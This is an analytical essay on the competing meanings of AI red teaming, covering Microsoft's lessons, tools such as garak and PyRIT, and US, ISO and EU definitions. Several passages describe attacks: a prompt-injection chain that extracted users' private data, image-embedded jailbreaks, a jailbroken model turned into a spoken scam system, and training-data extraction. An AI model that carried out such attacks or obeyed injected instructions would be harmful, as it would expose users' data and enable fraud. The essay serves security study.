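The actor doesn't have to be hostile, and isn't in two of the paper's five case studies. In one, the team sent an image generator prompts such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, then labelled the people in the pictures by hand. In the other, team members played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. The attack vocabulary fits this second case badly, because the case study lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic although a person in distress isn't trying to evade anything.

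The paper presents eight lessons, beginning with how to choose what to attack. The team starts from the harm a product could cause and works backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The same model is more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write stories. The choice of attacks also depends on the model's abilities. A small model that can't read text in a certain encoding won't follow instructions written in it, so testing for that attack would waste time.

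Attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Academic researchers often use a model's internal calculations to construct an attack, but this takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model. Microsoft's testers found that simple methods often worked just as well. One model that could read images usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the testers wrote the request on a picture.

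Attackers can also combine several simple methods into a serious attack. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted users' private data. Tests of the model alone could have found that it was vulnerable to prompt injection, but not that an attacker could use this to reach private data.

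AI systems still have ordinary security flaws, too. One AI service for processing videos used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could potentially have reached the service's internal resources by uploading a specially made file. The fix was to update FFmpeg and isolate it from the network, as it would have been for a service without AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that language models amplify existing security risks and add new ones.

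Two lessons are about dividing the work between people and machines. Automation lets the team try far more attacks and estimate how often each one succeeds. But people still have to decide which risks matter, and specialists have to judge answers in their own fields. Testers who read disturbing material all day also need breaks and psychological support.

Harmful content is also harder to assess than a security flaw, partly because the team may not know why a prompt produced it. Most security flaws are reproducible, and their severity is easier to judge, though judgements can still differ. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

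The final lesson is that securing AI systems is never finished. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a language model with access to untrusted text could produce any output, and that developers should assume this when designing products. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

The paper is Microsoft's own account of its work. It explains how the team thinks and includes good examples, but it gives no count of the flaws the team found and no comparison with what ordinary testing would have caught. It is better evidence of what a large company means by AI red teaming than of how well the method works.

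### Red teaming and benchmarking

One of the eight lessons is that AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same questions and scores the answers, which makes models easy to compare, but it can only measure harms the question writers anticipated. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can uncover a new kind of harm or one that arises only in a particular product.

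For example, when newer models seemed more persuasive than earlier chatbots, the Microsoft team wondered whether a criminal could use one to automate a scam. The testers jailbroke a model, gave it advice on persuasion, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech programs so that it could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. No existing set of questions would have led them to build this system. Once a red team has found such a problem, others can write a benchmark for it.

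NVIDIA makes a similar distinction. A red team that produces a failure once has shown that the failure is possible. A low benchmark score also reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, because its developer may have trained it on the benchmark's questions.

The distinction between red teaming and benchmarking is less clear in practice. Microsoft has other teams run standard benchmarks, but its red team's gender-bias test was also a small measurement with fixed questions. The team sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the results. Microsoft counts this as red teaming because the testers designed the questions for that product.

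### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026 Microsoft extended the term further when *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). EXTRA includes a network of outside specialists who can join Microsoft's tests that require knowledge of a particular language, region or technical field. Using such specialists makes sense, given how much Singapore's experts added to an American list of stereotypes.

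The other part consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft attaches no conditions to the money and expects no specific work in return. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for a group that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable language models. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000.

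Some of the labs study how to attack AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. A lab can therefore belong to a "red team alliance" without attacking a Microsoft product. This protects the labs' independence, but it also means membership isn't evidence that a lab has tested anything.

### Why scanners are sold as red teaming

Garak, a free tool from NVIDIA, scans language models for vulnerabilities. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues modelled it on Nmap, a program that finds the machines and services on a network (*garak*, 2024). Each of Garak's "probes" sends a model prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness, such as writing malicious software on request. Its "detectors" then check the replies for signs of failure, and a report lists the probes that succeeded most often.

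PyRIT, Microsoft's free toolkit, leaves more to the tester, who chooses an objective and combines ready-made parts: collections of prompts, programs that disguise them, attack strategies and scorers. One language model can conduct a whole conversation with the target while another checks whether the attack worked. *PyRIT* (2024) lists running benchmarks among the toolkit's uses, along with finding new jailbreaks, although Microsoft's red team says red teaming is not benchmarking.

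*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) found that garak, PyRIT and two similar tools shared a basic design, in which an attacker supplies prompts and an evaluator judges the replies. The paper called the tools scanners and the process automated red-teaming, and noted that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, had a category for such tools called "LLM Automated Benchmarking".

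The name "red teaming" is reasonable because the prompts are attacks, and some of the tools adapt them to the target's replies, which a list of known flaws can't do. Derczynski and colleagues also cite British military guidance that uses the term in its older sense of alternative analysis, and they want their tool, garak, to support that kind of exploration. Skilled testers were scarce, and garak let people without their experience try published attacks.

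By 2026 the commercial use of the term was looser. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, an article for Red Hat's developers, calls garak a vulnerability scanner and its use a "red teaming scan". Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists garak among 16 tools, including a research benchmark. An article in SecurityBrief US describes automated red teaming as "automated penetration testing". The security company 7ASecurity, in *How to Choose Between AI Red Teaming and an AI Security Assessment* (2026), instead reserves "AI red teaming" for a simulated attack that tests detection and response. A model scan cannot test these because it does not involve a blue team.

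These tools also share the limits of ordinary scanners. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a detector searching for particular words will find only the problem it was written for. Brokman and colleagues checked more than 1,000 replies by hand and found that all four tools made notable errors. At its worst, garak was wrong about 37% of the time in detecting successful attacks. The tools that used a language model as the judge were more reliable. These figures are for the 2024 versions.

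A long list of successful attacks can also be misleading, because thousands of successes may be one attack repeated, much like the "invisible" questions that DeepMind's automated attacker produced in 2022. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training AI agents on more prompt injections left them easier to hijack.

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the points open to attack, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and repair. A scanner helps mainly with two of these, exploitation and reporting. For the email assistant, a scanner could show that the model obeys hidden instructions, but a person would still have to find out which files the assistant can open and how the data could leave.

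## Why did the meanings diverge?

AI developers took the term "red teaming" from computer security but used it for work other than breaking into networks. AI testers found it harder than network testers did to agree on what counted as a failure and to fix one. They also had their own tools and journals, and little reason to give up a term that sounded rigorous.

The AI field adopted the term quickly. Majumdar and colleagues write that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew about red teaming unless they had worked in the armed forces or cybersecurity. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic had already used the term in papers that year. By August 2023, the public contest at DEF CON was called red teaming.

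### What counts as a failure

Testers can normally check whether a break-in happened, but whether a chatbot's reply is harmful can depend on who asked for it and why. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, deciding what counts as a failure or a harm is often "still deeply subjective".

To measure how much of the research on AI red teaming deals with disputed harms, Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on testing or attacking generative models by the risks they covered. A risk is "dissentive" if people may disagree about its definition or danger, as with hate speech. It is "consentive" if they agree that a properly working model should not produce it in any context, as with leaks of private data. Of the papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, and 14 with both. The other two fitted neither group because they proposed ways for testers to define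 the problems from scratch.

Disputed risks were the largest group whatever method the researchers used. Of the 20 papers in which people tested by hand, 15 covered only these risks, as did 12 of the 14 in which a program kept altering a prompt until it worked. A security tester would rarely deal with most of these risks. But the search for papers included the word "jailbreak", so some of the 104 papers may not have described their work as red teaming.

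The two kinds of risk are also harder to separate than the totals suggest, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge a spectrum between them. Their examples of agreed harms include producing phishing material, but CISA's red team needed convincing phishing emails for its authorised exercise in 2022, and a model that refused to write them would have made its job harder.

A developer can avoid some of the argument by treating its own policy as the standard. Feffer and colleagues note that asking a model how to build a bomb became a routine test, although related information appears on Wikipedia and in popular fiction. Developers had said that their models should not answer, so an answer showed that the guardrail had failed. Computer security also depends on an owner's rules, because access is unauthorised only if the owner has not allowed it. However, outsiders often dispute a company's definition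 of hate speech, while they seldom dispute its right to decide who can read its database.

### Faults that are hard to repair

Repairing a flaw and retesting works less well for AI models than for ordinary software, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Carnegie Mellon University. A small code change often fixes a software flaw, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. For example, by 2025 researchers had spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool recognition programs, but had made little progress in making the programs resistant.

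Computer security has some permanent weaknesses too. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure, but too many networks depend on it to replace it. Security specialists block known attacks, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, and recording a persistent weakness separately from each attack that uses it. Prompt injection would then be a class of weakness, and EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's assistant, one instance of it.

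One case shows how unclear it can be whether a flaw has been fixed. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text from its training data and told OpenAI. Feffer and colleagues write that OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed and banned it in the terms of use, but only after the researchers published their paper 90 days later. Sinha and colleagues, a group that shares three members with Feffer's, say that OpenAI patched the vulnerability and that Google later released models with the same weakness.

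Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* advises testers to run each prompt several times and report the risk as a probability. It calls this a big change from the "found it, fix it" approach of penetration testing.

Repairs to an AI model are harder to retest when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and the developer's repair has no effect. If the tries are independent, a tester who repeats the attack 20 times still has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing no success and wrongly concluding that the repair worked. It would take 59 failed tries to bring that chance below 5%. Some ordinary software faults are intermittent too, but a penetration tester can usually confirm a repair with far fewer tries.

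Developers also keep changing their models. Participants in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study of people who attack language models, found that a prompt that worked one day might not work the next. A list of successful prompts can therefore go out of date quickly, which is one reason to report an attack success rate instead. But reporting a rate makes red teaming look more like benchmarking, which Bullwinkel and colleagues insist is a different activity.

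### The people who are harmed

Sinha and colleagues write that cyber red teaming is mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. The organisation that pays for a test therefore has much to lose if someone exploits the flaws the test finds. Its customers can also suffer if someone steals their records, but they and the organisation both want to prevent the theft.

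A chatbot may cause harm without an attacker. One participant in the study by Inie and colleagues described ordinary problems to a model that was supposed to act as a counsellor, and it suggested suicide. Inie and colleagues distinguish the actor, who prompts a model, from the subject, who is exposed to its output. The participant was both and had not been trying to get a harmful answer.

In other cases, one person provokes the output and other people see it. A participant told the researchers about a website that generated illustrated stories for children. Someone used prompt injection to make it show pictures of people with their heads cut off. The same participant saw little harm in a rude reply that only the person who provoked it would read, but thought it was a problem when people tricked a social media bot into insulting others.

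The user's intention matters for some harms but hardly for others. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who goads a model for twenty turns is unlikely to be shocked when it produces something offensive. But it is still serious if the model reveals someone's private information after twenty turns. A team that only imitates attackers could spend too much time on offensive output that users deliberately provoke and miss the counsellor.

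AI testers widened their work to include such harms, but many continued to assume a hostile user. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, argue that this assumption still dominates and draws attention away from broader harms, such as models that reinforce racial stereotypes or treat speakers of some dialects worse.

### Separate research, tools and careers

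The best evidence that the two fields work separately comes from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?* (2025), a systematic review by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Sinha and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the review, used it to compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming, sorting the work in each paper by the stages of a security engagement.

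None of the AI papers reported scanning, vulnerability analysis, an attack on ordinary software, or the planning and agreements that come before a test. All 99 described an attack on an AI component, which none of the 69 cyber papers did. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two communities work mostly independently, with their own researchers, conferences and resources.

*What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a summary of the review by the AI security company Adversa AI, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers studied only direct attacks through prompts, and that eight described responsible disclosure (telling the developer about a flaw before publishing it). These figures need some caution because the summary also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%, while 93 out of 99 is 94%, and it does not explain the difference.

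The comparison is better evidence about publications than about practice. An academic who invents a jailbreak usually has no client to agree rules of engagement with. A cyber team can attack an AI component only if its target has one. Some corporate teams, including Microsoft's, do both kinds of work.

Differences in tools can keep the fields apart even when their aims overlap. Security testers have collections of well-maintained programs, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Sinha and colleagues describe most AI red-teaming tools as research code that is not regularly maintained and deals only with the model. That is less true of garak and PyRIT, which are backed by large companies. One CSET researcher catalogued 18 tools that could test a model directly and five that could only help testers, for example by writing prompts.

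CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* compares choosing tools for AI red teaming to equipping a red team that is testing a bank. Lockpicks help a tester get through a locked door but could give away one who is trying to win an employee's trust. Similarly, an AI team whose tools only send prompts will mostly find prompt-related problems. If the team calls this work red teaming, readers of its report may think it tested for more than that.

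AI researchers also learn to think about the work differently. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts for red teaming. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twenty treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for many different attacks that worked. The other two treated it as recognising unacceptable content, and judged their results against replies that people had already labelled.

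Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to the participants' training. They link the search approach to reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding success, and the other approach to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Their own figures make that doubtful, because only four participants named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field, while 14 named language models or natural language processing, so most of those 14 must have taken the search approach. The researchers also left out projects on security exploits when selecting participants, which helps explain why nobody described red teaming as breaking into software.

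The interviews are more convincing on what AI researchers value. One participant with a machine learning background disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect this with a research culture that rewards performance and novelty. A security consultant is more likely to please a client by finding an old flaw in the client's system, even with a well-known method.

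### How the name caught on

Many of the people who first attacked chatbots in public did not call it red teaming. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They looked for the people most active in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. The participants' jobs ranged from professor and penetration tester to inventory keeper at a cannabis farm.

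When the researchers asked participants what they called the activity, six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection. Participants could give more than one name. Other answers included gaming, hacking and jailbreaking, as well as scrying, alchemy and spellcasting, which had one mention each. The sample was small and not meant to be statistically representative, but the answers show that the activity had no settled name at the time.

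After analysing the interviews, Inie and colleagues themselves chose the term "LLM red teaming", where LLM stands for large language model. They gave five reasons: the participants were looking for a model's limits, meant no harm, wrote their prompts by hand, built on each other's ideas, and had what the researchers called an "alchemist mindset", which meant trying things without knowing why they worked. One participant compared it to "hacking at something with a machete".

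The first two reasons fit the older meaning well, since a red team attacks to help the defenders, but the others fit less well. The "team" was often a loose group of people sharing discoveries on Twitter, with no client or rules of engagement. Many did it for fun, and most kept no organised record of what they had tried. Requiring handwritten prompts would also exclude automated attacks such as DeepMind's in 2022. One participant who did call the manual work "AI red teaming" said it was "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming".

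Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher who described a similar choice. The researcher's team had studied forum users who tried to trick a chatbot into hate speech. The team reasonably presented the work as red teaming because the users were attempting a jailbreak, but the researcher said it could also pass for traditional research on detecting hate speech.

"Red teaming" also has an advantage over "prompt engineering" because it suggests the discipline of a military or security exercise. Feffer and colleagues asked whether the practice was concrete enough for regulation or "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". They argued that offering red teaming as the answer to every AI safety concern came close to security theatre, precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

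Part of Feffer and colleagues' evidence came from six case studies: tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. Testers found problems in all six, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release a model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while an external team may recommend it but lack the power to make it happen.

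The result is weak evidence that the exercises were only for show. Penetration tests seldom lead companies to abandon their websites either, because the tests are meant to get flaws repaired. The cases also came from public reports, and a company that cancelled a model after testing might never have published one. A more serious criticism is that developers often gave no details of their repairs, which made it hard to tell whether they had dealt with the risks. Feffer and colleagues warn that red teaming could then become a stamp of approval.

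They also read the comments on red teaming that companies, academics and civil society groups sent to NIST. Even companies experienced in the practice wanted clearer guidance, so developers were not simply keeping the term vague to mislead regulators. Nobody in these studies tested whether readers trust a result more when its title includes "red teaming". They probably do, but there is less evidence for this cause than for the others.

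### Is AI red teaming a branch of cybersecurity?

Sinha and colleagues want to reunite the fields. They call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution of cyber red-teaming" and argue mainly that attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or the software around it. A team that tests only one of these can't imitate such an attacker. Combining safe parts can also create a dangerous system, and a system can be secure even if some of its parts are not. EchoLeak fits this argument because it depended on faults in both the model and its surrounding software.

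They also argue that extending cybersecurity's methods to AI should take less work than starting again. Cybersecurity already has rules of engagement, procedures for disclosing flaws and established tools, and it has adapted to the internet, cloud services and household devices that go online. AI teams would have to state a realistic threat model and agree rules with the organisation they test. Security teams would learn to attack models and, where a test required it, consult specialists such as psychologists or virologists.

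This argument works well for attacks, but many harms don't involve one. When a model rejects a job applicant because of her name, there is no adversary looking for the easiest route. Sinha and colleagues recognise that social harms go beyond the usual concerns of cybersecurity, but would have teams consult experts on these harms only if the goals of the test include them. The red team and the organisation hosting the test agree on those goals. The paper's list of responsibilities includes only these two parties and leaves out the people the system might harm.

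An employer could therefore run an excellent red-team exercise under these rules without checking whether its model favoured men. It could also skip a separate bias test, but that omission would be easier to notice than a gap in the exercise's scope.

### Does AI need its own institutions?

Others think AI is too different from ordinary software to fit into cybersecurity, and worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues cite proposals for separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

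The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* makes the milder claim that red teaming as security professionals understand it is "not adequate for AI", which needs a wider range of techniques and skills. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* likewise contrasts traditional security testing with AI red teaming, which it defines to include harmful behaviour and misuse as well as vulnerabilities. That article comes from TrojAI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in persuading customers that they need a new kind of test.

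Sinha and colleagues reject separate institutions, but they provide some of the best arguments for them. They explain that common software vulnerabilities tend to result from specific mistakes, such as a badly set permission. But a model can fail in ways nobody predicted, and its developers may be unable to say why. An organisation used to sending out patches may have little to offer when there is no faulty line of code to correct. The weakness that reappeared in Google's models also suggests that someone needs to warn every developer whose model might share a flaw.

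Still, AI can require different skills without requiring different institutions. Someone who discovered an attack like EchoLeak would have to decide whether to report it as an AI flaw or a software flaw, and each centre might leave it to the other. Forrester warns that attackers still target the infrastructure around a model, which often goes untested because of the cost. One interviewee said of the necessary checks, "replace the word 'AI' with any software, and you would assess these controls". Forrester pairs that advice with a recommendation to measure risk as a probability, which suggests one team can use both approaches.

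### Red teaming before there is anything to attack

Majumdar and colleagues agree that AI teams should learn from cybersecurity, but think both fields have made red teaming too narrow. They see red teaming as a way of thinking critically about a whole system, which should start before the system exists. They divide a system's life into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They call red teaming across all seven stages "macro-level" and tests of the model itself "micro-level".

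At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who wants the project and why, and what the system must never be able to do. During design, it would look at how the parts might interact and whether people might rely too much on the system. Managers, lawyers and risk specialists would take part alongside engineers. Majumdar and colleagues don't want the team to measure its success by how many clever attacks it collects.

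By questioning a design early, a red team can prevent faults that later testing could only find. Before anyone built the email assistant, for example, a red team might have asked why it had to process strangers' messages together with confidential files. Separating the two could have blocked a whole class of attacks, whereas a filter stops only the ones it detects.

But this definition also covers much of good management. Companies already question the purpose of a project, check its legal risks and monitor it after release, under names such as product review and risk assessment. If all of this counts as red teaming, a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product after a series of meetings, even if nobody had tried to attack the product. The history of red teaming doesn't settle whether this work should count. Majumdar and colleagues say that red teaming began as strategic thinking,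 but the early war games also had an opponent who tried to win.

Majumdar and colleagues partly meet this objection by requiring an organisation to record each problem, decide how serious it is, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. They consider red teaming without those steps "merely a performative exercise". A meeting could satisfy their definition, but only if it produced specific findings and somebody acted on them.

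## What do laws and standards mean by red teaming?

The best-known legal definition of AI red teaming comes from the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed that October and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The definition covered nearly everything that AI developers then called red teaming. NIST reused much of the wording in guidance that is still in circulation.

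The definition mattered because the order attached duties to it. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023) reported that developers would have to submit test results for government review before releasing a new model. It also said that red teaming had an "expanded definition" in AI, which included any programme that let users see what prompts could lead to bad outputs.

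### The definition in Executive Order 14110

The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The word "structured" rules out a user who happens to get a bad answer, but the order didn't specify how much structure a test needed, so a written list of questions might have been enough. The phrase doesn't require testers to imitate an attacker, pursue an objective or test whether a blue team notices them. "Flaws" is also broader than "vulnerabilities", since a chatbot that gets train times wrong has a flaw even if nobody can exploit it.

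The order defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that used AI "in whole or in part". Testers could therefore examine the whole email assistant as well as the model inside it. A covert attack on a bank's ordinary network would not count as AI red teaming, because it would not look for flaws in an AI system.

The order added that this testing happens "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". That describes the expert testing of GPT-4 well, but it poorly describes a red-team exercise under the EU's financial rules, where testers attack live systems without most of the staff knowing. The word "often" makes both conditions optional, so an outsider who probed a public chatbot without telling its developer could still have been red-teaming it. The definition also didn't require testers to be independent, although a developer that chooses the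 testers and controls their access can influence what they find.

According to the order, red-teaming is "most often" done by dedicated red teams that use adversarial methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* concluded that the definition was clearly not limited to security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks, which is the natural reading of "most often". Someone could reply that the order would not have mentioned red teams and adversarial methods if neither mattered, and that a test without them should have needed some justification.

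The order differs most from security practice in its examples of faults, which include "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behaviour, "limitations" and the risk of misuse. An employer that tested a system with matched CVs would be looking for discriminatory outputs. A laboratory that measured a model's knowledge of viruses would be studying the risk of misuse, and a mathematics benchmark would reveal limitations. NIST's security definition would exclude all of these tests because it requires imitating an adversary's attack on an organisation, and none of them needs an attacker.

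There was good reason to define the term so broadly, because a narrower definition would have let a developer withhold evidence of bias on the grounds that it did not come from red teaming. But a broad definition also makes a duty to red-team easy to meet, because a developer can choose the least demanding activity that qualifies.

### What respondents asked NIST to clarify

The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for AI red-teaming tests, and NIST invited public comments. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), from the non-profit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked NIST in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* to define and distinguish between types of AI red teaming. They described four types already in use.

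In two of these, experts from inside or outside the developer look for unwanted behaviour, and Ee and colleagues compared both to stress testing. They compared large public contests, such as the one at DEF CON, to capture-the-flag events and bug bounties. In the remaining type, which they called "adversary simulation", skilled people pursue a malicious goal much as a real attacker would. Ee and colleagues considered this the closest to red teaming in cybersecurity. In a footnote, they likened automated attacks to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many unusual inputs.

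Their example of adversary simulation was a RAND study in which 14 teams of three researchers planned biological attacks. Some teams had access to one of two language models, while others had only the internet. Eight specialists then assessed the plans. The name is reasonable because the teams pursued an attacker's goal, but nobody attacked a computer system. The study was also a capability evaluation, because it compared the groups to see how much a model would help. Types can overlap in this way even when the list is careful.

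Ee and colleagues also wanted guidance on threat models, so that organisers would decide before testing began which attackers and harms mattered. They doubted adversary simulation was worth the cost for smaller risks or unintentional harm.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop the university held for that purpose, with speakers from NIST, universities and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It concludes that effective red teaming needs "a functional definition". Researchers at the workshop asked whether red teaming had to be adversarial or could simply look for flaws. One speaker on industry practice wanted legislation to define the term.

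Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor, welcomed the order's mention of a specific method for assessing risk, but pointed out that it didn't say what the method involved or how to do it well. The first of her proposed criteria was whether the test covers a model alone or the system around it, which the order's definition did not require anyone to specify.

### NIST's Generative AI Profile

In 2024, NIST published its Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) as voluntary guidance. Its short definition of AI red teaming closely follows the order's, but adds "inaccurate" outputs to the harmful and discriminatory ones and omits the reference to dedicated teams and adversarial methods. A longer description in the same appendix says that the exercises also "stress test safeguards".

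NIST did divide red teaming into types, but according to who takes part:

- **General public:** ordinary users, who may work from instructions and tend to be more effective in large groups.
- **Expert:** specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity.
- **Combination:** both groups, with experts perhaps checking or changing the prompts that the public writes.
- **Human / AI:** people working with an AI system, which can cost less than using people alone.

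This helps an organiser decide whom to recruit, but it gives little information about what the testers did. A doctor who checks a chatbot's medical advice and a hacker who steals patients' records through the same chatbot would both be doing "expert" red teaming. The respondents had asked for help distinguishing such activities. The Profile itself lists "consistency in use of defining key terms" among measures for governing AI.

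NIST also classed red teaming as "structured public feedback", along with field tests, surveys and focus groups. That category suits the American and Singaporean public exercises, but it fits poorly when a company's own security staff do the red teaming. NIST recommends that organisers of such feedback follow the rules for research on human subjects, including informed consent. Those rules are sensible when members of the public read disturbing text, but they would be hard to apply to employees whom a red team is trying to deceive.

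### How ARIA separates three kinds of test

NIST used the term more narrowly in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which tested AI applications in three ways (NIST, 2025). In *model testing*, the application receives a set of prompts written in advance. In *red teaming*, people use adversarial prompts or stress testing to see whether the application's guardrails hold. *Field testing* examines what happens when people use the application in realistic conditions.

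The scenarios were harmless substitutes for serious risks. In one, red-teamers tried to make an application reveal the endings of television programmes, which stood in for private or dangerous information. In another, they tried to get a meal planner to suggest ingredients that a user could not eat, which represented risks from personalisation, such as harmful bias. In the last, they tried to make a travel planner confidently state something false, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.

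An application could also fail by refusing to share something it was allowed to share. Field testers used the same kinds of application but were told to plan a meal or a trip that suited them.

NIST combined annotators' judgements and testers' opinions into a score of up to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. The meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, 3.39 in red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. The order was reversed for the television application, which scored 2.29 in model testing, 3.55 in red teaming and 4.29 in field testing. Red teaming gave the highest score only for the travel planner, so a report with only the red-teaming scores would have missed the worst result for the other two applications.

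These scores come from a small pilot, with only eight prompts for the meal planner, and they are not failure rates. But they illustrate why it helps to keep the three kinds of test separate. The pilot also showed that it can be hard to judge whether a simple guardrail has failed. Annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 annotations on that question.

ARIA's definition of red teaming requires human testers, although the Profile's types include red teaming by AI and people together. NIST limits ARIA's definitions to the ARIA report, so they don't replace the Profile's. The table applies the wording of three American definitions to some activities that people call red teaming.

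| Activity | Executive Order 14110 | NIST's security glossary | ARIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A covert attack on a bank's ordinary network | No, because it does not test an AI system | Yes | No |
| An attack that makes an email assistant leak files | Yes | Yes, if it imitates an attack on the organisation | Yes, if a person tries to break a guardrail against leaks |
| People trying to jailbreak a chatbot | Yes | Only if the jailbreak threatens an organisation's security | Yes |
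| A program trying to jailbreak a chatbot by itself | Yes | Only if the jailbreak threatens an organisation's security | No, because the testers must be people |
| Matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name | Yes | No | No, because fixed prompts are model testing |
| Measuring a model's knowledge of viruses without its safeguards | Yes | No | No, because there is no guardrail to test |

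### The unfinished international standard

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, are working on a document that could settle some of this. They registered the project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, "Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming", in April 2025. Its planned contents include definitions, ways of choosing objectives and methods of attack, and procedures for reporting findings. It is meant to apply to every type of AI system.

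*ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a page from the German standards institute DIN, still listed the document as an approved work item in August 2026, a stage well before publication. The finished document would be a technical specification, which is voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires it.

According to DIN, a joint group from the committees for AI and for software engineering is responsible for the standard, and the plan is to align its methods with existing software-testing standards where appropriate. The standard is therefore more likely to describe a documented test of an AI system than a covert exercise against an organisation, although its scope would allow for attacks.

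ISO (2025) has already published Part 2 of the series, an overview of how to test AI systems. A working group has drafted Part 8, on the quality of systems that answer written prompts with text. Part 8 overlaps with the part discussed above because ISO counts safety as part of quality and includes red teaming among the methods of assessment.

Singapore proposed Part 8. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* described red teaming as a method "where ethical hackers simulate cyberattacks", which is a strange description of a way to assess the quality of a chatbot's answers. Singapore's IMDA had told testers in its 2024 challenge to behave like ordinary users.

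### Adversarial testing in EU law

The EU's AI Act mostly uses the term "adversarial testing" instead of "red teaming". Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Systemic risks are large-scale harms that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Recital 114, which explains the rule's purpose, adds that the testing can be done internally or, where appropriate, by independent outsiders.

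The act mentions red teaming as an example of adversarial testing. The law firm CMS's *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a requirement that a model's technical documentation describe any measures for "adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)". A developer could therefore meet the requirement with adversarial tests that it doesn't call red teaming. But a bias test with no adversary would not clearly qualify, although it would have fitted the American order's definition.

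Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The duty falls on the model's provider, so a shop that adds someone else's model to its website does not normally have to carry out adversarial testing under this article. It may still have reason to test. CMS warns that a company that connects a model to its own documents and sells the result can be liable for a defective product. CMS also considers that company responsible for the red teaming needed to find malicious output.

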